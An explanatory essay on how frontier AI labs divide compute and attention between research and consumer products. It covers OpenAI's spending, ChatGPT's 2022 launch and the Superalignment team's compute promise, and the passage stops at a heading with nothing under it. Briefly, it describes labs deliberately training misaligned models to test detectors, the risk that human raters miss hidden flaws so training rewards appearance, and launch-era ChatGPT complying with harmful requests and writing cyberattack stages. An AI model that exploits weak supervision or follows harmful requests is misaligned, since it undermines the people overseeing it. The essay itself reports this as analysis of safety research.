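# Research and consumer products at frontier AI labs: can one organisation do both?

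## What research and products compete for inside an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though each lab has its own definition. Some also aim for superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most labs also sell products, of which ChatGPT is the most famous. Research and products compete for the same chips, staff and attention from a few executives, but each can also help the other. The industry has not settled whether one organisation can do both well, and labs have taken quite different approaches.

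What a lab sells affects whether it can combine research and products. Consumer products, such as chatbot apps, serve individuals and earn money from subscriptions or advertising. Enterprise products serve businesses and developers, who usually pay by seat or by use. When a business that pays by use asks for more work, its payments cover the extra chips needed, but every question from a free chatbot user costs the lab a little money.

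A lab with a product-first strategy decides what to train and build based on the needs of its current products and customers. Under a research-first strategy, the lab pursues more general capability or safety, and products are incidental or have to wait. The extreme version of research-first is the "straight shot", which means building superintelligence without releasing any products on the way. Real labs mix the two strategies, and some decisions fit either one. For example, customers pay for a better coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision), and the lab can also use it to speed up its own experiments.

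### How a lab makes a model and runs it

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and software adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant, because it has only practised continuing text. Labs then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the lab trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is one method of alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend.

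Before training a full-scale model, researchers test their ideas on smaller ones, because nobody can work out on paper which changes to the data or the training method will help at full scale. Many of the ideas fail. Research compute is the computing power used for both these experiments and training.

A lab needs chips to run a model after it goes on sale, as well as to train it. For every answer, the lab runs the model to generate text one fragment of a word at a time, which engineers call inference, or serving. The lab pays for a training run once, but the cost of serving grows with the number of users, the length of the answers and the number of steps an agent takes.

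### Dividing one stock of chips

Research and products compete for computing power. In *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, Anthropic's finance chief describes daily meetings that divide it between model development, the company's internal use and customers. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company can shift work around because it spent years building software that matches jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Writing about Jalapeño, a chip it designed, OpenAI notes that training, high-volume serving and always-on agents make different demands on chips, networks and power supply.

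The most detailed public estimate of the split between research and products is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, started from press reports of figures OpenAI had shown to investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (answering users), and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch added the two, which gives about $5 billion for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion for inference.

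Epoch estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs, the ones that produced released models. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $346 million. For most other models, Epoch estimated the number of calculations used in training and converted that into a dollar cost. The total for about a year's releases was only some $500 million.

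Roughly nine dollars in ten of OpenAI's spending on research computing went on something other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other uses as experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before a big run, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu also found that final runs took a minority of the spending at two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed it. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. These are shares of money, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

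The 2024 figures come from investor documents dated September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Estimates of how OpenAI split its compute between research and inference in 2025 differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the split as about even. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a total cloud bill of $16.3 billion, so an even split would put research at about $8 billion, close to the $9 billion that Epoch AI had earlier taken from OpenAI's projections. In a separate analysis of profitability, Epoch AI put inference at 40 per cent. OpenAI's audited accounts then leaked. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research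 and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering what a company sells. Quartz (2026) reported the same numbers. If the first item is mostly computing for training, as Zitron thinks likely, the split was 64 to 36 in favour of research.

| OpenAI's compute spending | Research and training | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Epoch AI | about $5bn | $1.8bn | about 26% |
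| 2025, Epoch AI | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| 2025, Zitron, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6bn | $6.0bn | about 36% |

On any of these numbers, serving grew much faster than research, from about a quarter of the money to between a third and a half. Research spending still rose by at least 60 per cent in a year, because the total stock of chips was growing. The power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. When people at a lab complain that products are taking resources from research, they may well mean that research's share has fallen, or that it could have had more.

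The 2026 figures for compute spending don't separate research from products. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, Epoch AI reports. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to Forlini. By Epoch AI's reading, most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but its sales have multiplied since and that share may have changed. Training and inference may also be getting harder to separate. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, quotes Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's data-centre programme: "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." His point was that OpenAI's models are now in training more or less all the time.

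### What a surge of free users does

Yearly totals don't show the short periods when research and products compete most. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, half for research and half for serving users. Paying customers use 30,000 of the serving chips, and free users use the other 20,000. If a popular new feature doubles free use within a week, the lab needs 20,000 more chips for serving, but new data-centre capacity takes months to arrive.

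If the lab decides to serve everybody, research drops from 50,000 chips to 30,000, a cut of 40 per cent. If a final training run is using 5,000 of the research chips, about the proportion Epoch found at OpenAI, managers will leave it alone because interrupting it would delay the next model. Experiments then take the whole cut, dropping from 45,000 chips to 25,000, and a programme of tests that should have taken nine weeks takes sixteen. Customers don't notice the change, and the loss becomes visible only later, when there are ideas the lab hasn't tried.

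The lab can also respond to a shortage of compute in other ways. It can cap free use or give free users a smaller, cheaper model, at the risk of losing them to a competitor. It can also pay extra to rent chips at short notice. According to Sacra, an investor-research site, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. A surge of customers who pay by use would cause the same shortage in the first week, but their payments would help fund the compute needed to end it.

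### What products give back to research

Products most obviously help research by bringing in revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion, a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look different. In the figures Zitron published, revenue was $13.07 billion and delivering the products cost $7.5 billion. That left about $5.6 billion, against sales and marketing costs of $5.73 billion. On those numbers, revenue roughly covered the cost of delivering and promoting the products but contributed nothing to the $19.18 billion spent on research and development, which had to come from outside money.

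ChatGPT still helps OpenAI fund its research, because investors put in money largely on the strength of the products. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that an OpenAI presentation forecasts revenue rising from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, with about $856 billion spent on compute and infrastructure over the period. Lenders and investors who rely on such a forecast will watch user numbers closely, so a bad quarter for the product can reduce research funding by more than the lost revenue.

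Long contracts make it hard for a lab to accept lower sales for a while in order to focus on research. Forlini found in Anthropic's share prospectus that its commitments to pay for computing power and infrastructure come to at least $542 billion and could reach $567 billion, in deals that run for up to twenty years.

Products also bring feedback. Developers can use ratings and complaints in training, and millions of users will find failures that a few hundred testers missed. This is the case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models early so that the developer and society learn from real use. It works best for faults that users can see during a conversation, and less well for faults that appear only in more capable systems or that users like.

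Competition for customers can also determine the research timetable. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and that OpenAI probably decided against a larger run because it would have taken longer and competition was fierce.

### Why strong rewards pull effort the wrong way

Economists have a standard reason to expect trouble when one organisation does two jobs like these. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set it out in a 1991 paper on what they called multitask problems. An employer hires a worker to do two tasks, and the worker puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second. The employer cannot see effort, only a noisy measure of each, x₁ = t₁ + error and x₂ = t₂ + error, and pays a fixed wage plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. In the simplest version, an hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker cares only about total effort, t₁ + t₂. If α₁ is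 even slightly larger than α₂, the worker will therefore put all of that effort into the first task.

If the measure of the second task is very poor, a bonus tied to it would mostly reward luck. Workers who dislike risk would want extra pay to accept such a bonus, so the employer sets the bonus rate, α₂, close to zero. Any reward for the first task then draws effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is essential, and people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonuses.

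Managers at a lab can check user growth every morning, but they have no equally good measure of safety work. An accident that never happened leaves no record, and a test may find nothing wrong because the model is safe or because the test is weak.

In a milder version with numbers, staff have some taste for safety work. Each person on a product team works 40 hours a week and, without a bonus, splits them evenly between growth and safety. Each unit of bonus for growth moves ten hours from safety to growth. (The person picks growth hours g to maximise b × g − (g − 20)²/20, where b is the bonus, and the best choice is g = 20 + 10b.) Each growth hour adds one point to measured growth. The lab needs both kinds of work, so let the true value of the week be the square root of growth hours times safety hours.

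| Bonus for growth | Growth hours, and measured growth | Safety hours | True worth to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit of bonus raises measured growth by half but lowers true worth, which nobody can observe directly, by 13 per cent. The second unit wipes out the remaining true worth, while managers see measured growth reach another record. This can happen even if nobody on the team is careless or cynical.

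There are fair objections to applying this to AI labs. Hours are not really fixed, since a rich lab can hire, although experienced researchers are scarce. Safety is also partly measurable, because labs test for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but a reward for passing those tests can draw effort away from problems that no test covers. The most serious objection is that the two tasks may support each other. If work on reliability makes a model both safer and easier to sell, a reward for sales also encourages safety work, a case that Holmström and Milgrom's mathematics allows for. How well the argument applies to a given lab therefore depends largely on how much of its safety work customers would pay for.

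Chips pose the same problem as staff time. An executive who assigns a thousand chips to running products can see the effect on revenue within a month, while researchers using the same chips might produce nothing for a year. The 2025 dispute inside OpenAI over research credits was about this kind of allocation.

### Separate units under shared leadership

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to design jobs around what the employer can measure. Measurable tasks go in one job with strong bonuses, and tasks that are hard to measure go in another with flat pay. The management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman reached a similar answer, which they call the ambidextrous organisation. The established business and the exploratory one each have their own staff, routines and culture, so that the habits of the first do not stifle the second. The heads of both report to the same senior executives,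 who ensure that the new unit can still use the old one's money, customers and know-how. Meta and Microsoft set up superintelligence teams roughly on this pattern in 2025, and Google has its own frontier lab in Google DeepMind.

In a 2004 Harvard Business Review article, O'Reilly and Tushman looked at 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation in established companies. More than 90 per cent of the attempts with the ambidextrous structure succeeded, a far higher rate than with any other structure. The sample is small, and the structure may not explain all of the success, since executives tend to give a separate unit and their personal backing to projects they already believe in.

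Separating research from product work spares researchers a daily conflict of goals, but it has the known weakness of passing that conflict to a few executives, who answer to investors and have their own measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Separation also works less well when the units share something scarce. A newspaper can give its website a separate newsroom, but a second fleet of AI chips costs billions. Even Google and Meta, which Epoch AI estimates together own about a third of the world's AI compute, may let their frontier labs use only about half of what they have, because cloud customers and recommendation systems need the rest. Executives can promise the research unit a fixed share of the chips in advance, which protects it from having to compete for them every week, but only as long as they keep the promise when demand for the product jumps.

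## ChatGPT's launch as a research preview, without a mobile app

OpenAI faced its first big jump in demand in December 2022, days after it put a free chatbot called ChatGPT on the web. The company had about 300 staff and hadn't prepared for the jump or for running a consumer business. Phone users had to open ChatGPT in a browser until OpenAI released an app in May 2023.

### A lab with no plan for a product

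OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders and first backers, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, feared that Google would reach AGI first and keep the technology to itself. They promised to publish their research and give away their code. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman recalls that the group trained software to play video games and had no revenue, no business model and "no plan for a product".

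Computing soon cost more than the donors were giving. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that they had pledged $1 billion but handed over only a fraction of it, while the cost of training neural networks reached tens of millions of dollars. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. It capped their returns at a multiple of what they put in and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology.

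In an interview with Hendrix (2023) for *The Saga at OpenAI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes two kinds of people who joined after the change. Some wanted to build products, and others came because they believed the nonprofit could still halt the commercial work if necessary.

OpenAI's first commercial product, released in 2020, was an API through which other companies' programs could send text to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and get text back. A new group called Applied built it. Evan Morikawa, an engineer who joined that October, was interviewed for *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023). When he joined, the company had about 150 people. A handful worked in Applied, and nearly everyone else did research. GPT-3 sold modestly. Altman told Stratechery that copywriting was the only field in which customers built a real business on it.

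OpenAI's products paid for little of its spending in 2022, and investors covered the rest. Documents that Kahn obtained show projected revenue of just under $30 million for the year, against $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other costs. (Kahn gives the net loss as $544.5 million, but that is the sum of the three costs. After revenue it would be nearer $515 million.)

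Commercial work may still have influenced the research. Several insiders told Kahn that OpenAI's broad research agenda had narrowed mostly to language, and some former employees said the pressure to work on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment, partly because those models had immediate commercial uses. Altman and Sutskever defended the choice as a focus on the most promising route to AGI. It's hard to tell from outside which motive mattered more, since language models were both the most promising research direction and the easiest thing to sell. About a dozen staff, many of whom worked on safety, left in 2021 and founded Anthropic, and some of their former colleagues said the new direction was one reason they left.

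### A chatbot that its makers doubted

ChatGPT started in early 2022 as a way to improve language models. GPT-3 often failed to give users what they wanted, and one team thought conversation would help because people's replies constantly show whether the last answer was any good. According to the post that introduced ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), the company started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI then applied RLHF.

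That summer a few engineers and designers from Applied, some researchers and Brockman took over a room and began trying out product ideas, Morikawa told Gergely. OpenAI had about 200 testers, and Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that it had to pay them to use the chatbot. According to Kahn, testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. In the autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot and tried to build expert assistants for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes report in which Brockman says of the chatbot, "None of us were that enamored by it."

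Staff had reason to think poorly of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, because they had been using GPT-4 for months after it finished training in August 2022. Brockman told Stratechery that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. People outside OpenAI could not use GPT-4 and would compare ChatGPT with the other chatbots of the day, which were much worse.

OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Altman and a few others wanted to release the chat interface first, using GPT-3.5. Altman says most of their colleagues expected it to flop, but he decided to go ahead. Rachitsky writes in *Inside ChatGPT* that the launch came ten days after that decision.

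The team launched ChatGPT with few features. In OpenAI (2025), an episode of the company's podcast, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says they left out conversation history although they expected people to want it. It was the first feature users asked for. On the same podcast, research chief Mark Chen recalls that Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The team dropped the name "Chat with GPT-3.5" at about the same time.

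OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview". In the launch post, the company warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, changed its answers when a user rephrased the question, and complied with harmful requests. It asked users to report such problems and offered up to $500 in API credits as prizes for feedback.

### The first weeks

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

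Traffic rose every day until the servers failed, then fell at night, and each night people at OpenAI concluded that the fad was over. The next day's peak was higher. Turley first thought the dashboard was broken, and on the second day he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users. Altman told Stratechery in 2025 that by the fifth day he knew what was coming, because he had watched start-ups such as Airbnb and Dropbox take off when he worked at the start-up investor Y Combinator. But Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast, remembers Altman telling the company Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. This small discrepancy is a reason to give more weight to what people said at the time, since most of the detailed accounts of the launch come from people looking back on a success.

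Almost everything broke. Turley lists the graphics chips that run the model, the database connections, and the limits that outside suppliers placed on OpenAI's traffic. Brockman singles out the login system's failure as humbling. OpenAI was also running the model on inefficient code, although its researchers had faster versions, so a group of people dropped their other work to add those improvements. When the site was down, visitors saw an apology with a short poem, which Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote. The staff made do with this page through the winter holiday.

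Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" for each exchange with a user. If a million people a day each had five exchanges at three cents, the bill would be $150,000 a day, or about $4.5 million a month. The whole company had been earning less than $2.5 million a month. By January ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. Altman says launching with the weaker model turned out to be lucky, because GPT-4 would have drawn even more users to systems that were already failing.

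### From preview to product

| Date | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, free, on the web |
| December 2022 | Conversation history |
| February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus, a subscription at $20 a month |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 in ChatGPT, for subscribers |
| 18 May 2023 | iPhone app, in the United States first |
| July 2023 | Android app |

OpenAI introduced the subscription to deal with the shortage of chips. On BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley explains that a company can't take a product down every time it runs out of capacity, and that charging was "a way of gracefully turning users away". The team settled on $20 after asking people on its Discord chat server what they would pay. The subscription was the start of OpenAI's consumer revenue, which reached billions of dollars within a few years.

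OpenAI kept Research and Applied as separate organisations, in line with the management theory in the previous section, which favours separate units under shared leadership. But it also put researchers inside the ChatGPT team, mostly people who specialised in the last stages of training. Morikawa told Gergely that OpenAI wanted to avoid a culture in which researchers only run experiments and product staff only want to make money. He argued that many requests that sound like product work, such as making answers shorter or more accurate, are research questions, and that features such as web browsing and running code had started as research ideas.

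Morikawa was explaining how his own team released features so quickly. He doesn't discuss what those researchers would otherwise have worked on. Applied had about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022 and 130 by November 2023, when the company had roughly 700 people.

ChatGPT's iPhone app arrived 169 days after the website. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT app for iOS* (2023) lists voice input and chat history synced across devices, and says the app would reach other countries within weeks and Android "soon". Subscribers got GPT-4 and faster replies. Although ChatGPT had launched as a research preview, O'Brien (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT debuts an iPhone app in its latest challenge*, described the app's release as a challenge to Google's dominance of search.

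Before OpenAI released a mobile app, other developers offered theirs. Some used OpenAI's API to build their own chatbots, and Inverse's *OpenAI's First Official iOS App Makes ChatGPT Simpler Than Ever* gives the search service Perplexity as a respectable example. Others took advantage of ChatGPT's name. One reader commenting on MacRumors' (2023) report of the official app complained that a search for "ChatGPT" in Apple's store brought up unofficial apps first, and wondered what those apps were doing. OpenAI earned money from developers who paid to use its API, whereas free visitors to its own site only cost it money. But in mid-January 2023, companies that wanted to use ChatGPT itself in their products were still joining a waiting list, so an early app that claimed to offer it through the API was presumably using an older model.

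### Why there was no app

In November 2022 the team had ten days and wanted feedback quickly. They left out even conversation history, so they were unlikely to build an iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Phone users could open the website in a browser, and Creative Bloq's *ChatGPT is finally available for iPhone* notes that they relied on it until May 2023.

Turley explains the modest launch by saying that ChatGPT "was intended to be a demo", which OpenAI would wind down after a month. He said this in 2026, but Altman's launch-day posts, collected by Willison, also called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Neither those posts nor the launch announcement mentioned closing it after a month, and OpenAI wrote then that it planned regular updates to the model. Still, Altman remembers that GPT-4 was due out in January, so a one-month demo would have fitted the schedule.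 Such a plan would explain why there was no app at launch, but by February OpenAI was selling subscriptions and the app was still three months away.

A shortage of serving capacity better explains the missing app in those months. An app would have brought more people to a service that was already turning users away at login. Morikawa told LeadDev that chip supply was by far one of the biggest challenges in scaling ChatGPT. OpenAI's decisions to give GPT-4 to paying users first and to release the app in one country before the rest also fit this explanation. But Turley, Brockman and Morikawa all discuss the shortage without connecting it to the missing app, so that link is an inference.

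In September 2026, Brockman gave another account of the launch. He said he knew GPT-4 would be important and wanted OpenAI to practise serving a model to the public before GPT-4 came out. A website would be enough for that. In January 2023, however, he had told Kahn that OpenAI released the chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary" after the expert assistants ran into trouble, and that he hadn't known whether it would work. Both accounts can be true, since a team might release a product it has doubts about partly for the practice. But the later account makes the launch sound much more planned.

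OpenAI may also have launched ChatGPT without an app out of caution. It presented ChatGPT from the first day as one step in a gradual release of its technology, and promised continuing safety improvements when it launched the iPhone app. Caution is a reasonable explanation for releasing the app country by country. It explains the initial lack of an app less well, because anyone with a phone could already reach the same model through the browser. An app would have brought more users and more misuse, but OpenAI let its website grow to 100 million users without one.

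The team may also have thought of ChatGPT as something people used at a desk. Turley calls the early version "a pretty worky product", with use that dropped at weekends and in the summer, whereas today most use is on phones. But the lack of an app was probably part of the reason people used it at their desks.

These accounts suggest that OpenAI never deliberately decided to go without an app. At first it had no reason to build one, and by the time it did, it was short of chips and engineers. A product-first company would have planned a phone app from the beginning. OpenAI started to look more like such a company in May 2023, when it hired Peter Deng to run engineering, product and design for ChatGPT as one group. It released the iPhone app the same month.

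### Why release it in November

The interviews and press reports also differ on why OpenAI released a chatbot when it did. Altman's explanation is that if GPT-4 and a chat interface had arrived together, people who had seen neither would have felt that a machine had passed the Turing test, which assesses whether people can tell a computer from a human in conversation. He wanted to "break it out" and let people try the interface first, with a weaker model.

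Reporters who spoke to insiders in 2023 heard more about competition. According to the Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI revived the chatbot in November after the alternatives failed to catch on and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off excitement about AI. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI, and that the leadership then told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI was also raising money at the time. Kahn notes that a cynic might link the launch to the fundraising, and that OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

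These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Altman explains why OpenAI used GPT-3.5 and held back GPT-4, while the reports about rivals explain why it hurried. Altman also says the hurry was because GPT-4 was planned for January, so the preview had to come out before the holidays to be of any use. That is plausible, but he said it more than two years later and had little reason to mention Anthropic. The Atlantic relied on employees who spoke within a year of the events.

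### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI defended the launch as iterative deployment. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told Kahn in January 2023 that "you cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab," because a developer can't guess how people will use or misuse a model. She cited GPT-3. OpenAI hadn't foreseen that writing software would become one of the model's most popular uses. It had worried most about political disinformation, but found that the most common abuse was advertising spam. Murati also argued that early releases soften the shock to society by giving people some warning of what is coming.

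Chen said on OpenAI's podcast in 2025 that waiting for a model to become useful makes no sense, because there is no single point at which everyone agrees that it has. Turley, on the same podcast, compared OpenAI's early releases to hardware, which a company ships rarely and has to get right first time. ChatGPT became more like ordinary software, with frequent small updates that the team could withdraw if they went wrong. The launch is fairly good evidence for their view. The people who knew GPT-3.5 best had guessed at most 100,000 users, and further discussion among them was unlikely to produce a better forecast.

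A company can't undo a launch's effect on its rivals the way it can withdraw a bad update. Google had hesitated to release its own chatbot for fear of damaging its reputation. After ChatGPT launched, Google's executives declared a "red alert", planned 20 new AI products for the year and decided to "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept, according to New York Times reporting that Kahn summarises. By the following May, CNN wrote that the release had "quickly sparked a new AI arms race". This is a serious problem if early releases are meant to give society time to adjust, because the release that warned the public also led competitors to move faster.

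OpenAI's defenders can answer that the race was coming anyway. Several labs had similar chatbots by then, and one of them would probably have gone first within a year or so. The Decoder reported at the launch, in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, that DeepMind had shown a chatbot called Sparrow and decided against releasing it on safety grounds. But a year is a long time in this field, and the race made it harder for labs to hold models back because of safety or their reputation.

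The launch also caused problems for people who hadn't agreed to take part in the experiment. Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, had to ban ChatGPT's answers because so many were plausible but wrong. School districts in New York, Baltimore and Los Angeles blocked the chatbot on their networks. Researchers at the security firm Check Point got it to write every stage of a cyberattack. OpenAI learned from all this, as iterative deployment intends, but moderators and teachers did much of the work. Some critics told Kahn that the approach was like handing out loaded guns to find out whether people would shoot each other.

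The launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees who hadn't worked on it, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened, according to the Atlantic passage quoted in Willison. This may have been less serious than it sounds. Mayne points out that GPT-3.5 had been available for months, so staff could easily see the launch as a new way to reach an old model. OpenAI had also used RLHF to reduce harmful answers, and ran a filter for unsafe content. But it was the new interface that brought in 100 million people, most of whom would never have used an API. Staff who worked on misuse might have pointed out this difference if they had known about the launch.

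A former employee made a broader complaint to Kahn, that OpenAI had limited access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, for fear of misuse, then quickly dropped the limits when rivals released similar tools. OpenAI replied that careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems. Sutskever insisted that safety work was growing and had become every team's responsibility instead of a single team's. That could mean that everyone took safety seriously, but on the multitask argument in the previous section, it could also mean that safety had become the hardest part of each person's job to measure.

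OpenAI showed restraint with GPT-4, its more capable model. It waited about six months after training to release it, through the period when ChatGPT's success made the commercial case for release strongest.

ChatGPT's success made the disagreement inside OpenAI worse. Hao told Hendrix that staff who had joined to build products saw 100 million users as proof of what the technology could earn, and wanted to launch more. Those who had joined because of the nonprofit saw people using a powerful tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and took this as proof that the company should slow down.

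Altman had mixed feelings too. When Stratechery asked in 2025 whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, he chose the site. But he also remembered going home one night soon after the launch with his head in his hands and telling his partner that it was "really bad". He had coached enough founders to know that running a big consumer company takes over a person's life. He said he couldn't complain, since he had the best job in technology, but "what I wanted was to get to run an AGI research lab", and he hadn't expected to run a big consumer internet company.

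## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised share of computing power, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, seven months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, a research group with no product to develop. The team was to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had at the time. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. Labs rarely quantify their safety commitments, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare a promise with what the researchers received.

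### What the team was for

Sutskever, still chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. They hoped to solve the central technical problems in four years.

RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's answers. A rater can tell which of two short summaries is better, but probably can't tell which of two programs, each a million lines long, has a hidden flaw, so training will favour whichever looks better. Leike and Sutskever expected that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that OpenAI would need new methods.

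The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. To train it, they would have other AI systems help people evaluate its work. They would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. To test these checks, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks detected them.

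In December 2023 the team published an experiment on the first part of this plan, using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and when the researchers also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. So a strong model can partly make up for poor supervision, but GPT-4 still fell well short of what it could do after training on correct answers.

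Leike and Sutskever defined success as producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. That is a sensible standard for science, but it gives a manager almost nothing to assess each quarter. OpenAI had given this hard-to-measure task to a separate team, as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend under their multitask argument, but the team still had to get its chips from the same executives as everybody else.

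### A fifth of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on aligning superintelligence. The phrase "secured to date" meant that the amount would not grow with the company's capacity. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it promised 20. If its capacity tripled each year for two years, it would have 900 units, and the promised 20 would be about 2 per cent of them. A promise of 20 per cent of whatever capacity it had at the time would have grown to 180 units. Tripling is realistic, since the power capacity of OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled in 2025.

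The phrase "over the next four years" was more ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the share. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Assuming, as before, that capacity triples every year, these readings give the following results.

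| Reading of the promise | Year 1, out of 100 | Year 2, out of 300 | Year 3, out of 900 | Year 4, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| 2 units for three years, then the rest | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) |

Under the first reading, the researchers would get four times as much computing power as under either of the others. There is a case for the last reading, because a team that plans to build an automated researcher and then run it at scale will need most of its chips late. But under that reading, OpenAI could also have given the team almost nothing for three years and still been on schedule.

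"Secured" is also vague. It could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also capacity it had arranged but not yet received. Nor did OpenAI specify whose work would count toward the promised share. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment experiments done elsewhere in the company. It could not fairly have counted work on ChatGPT's safety, because it described the new effort as an addition to that work.

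Most readers in July 2023 probably took the promise to mean that the team would get a fifth of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, and researchers who wanted to run large experiments had good reason to find the number attractive. A vague promise can attract recruits while leaving the company free to decide later what it owes them.

### Whether the computing power arrived

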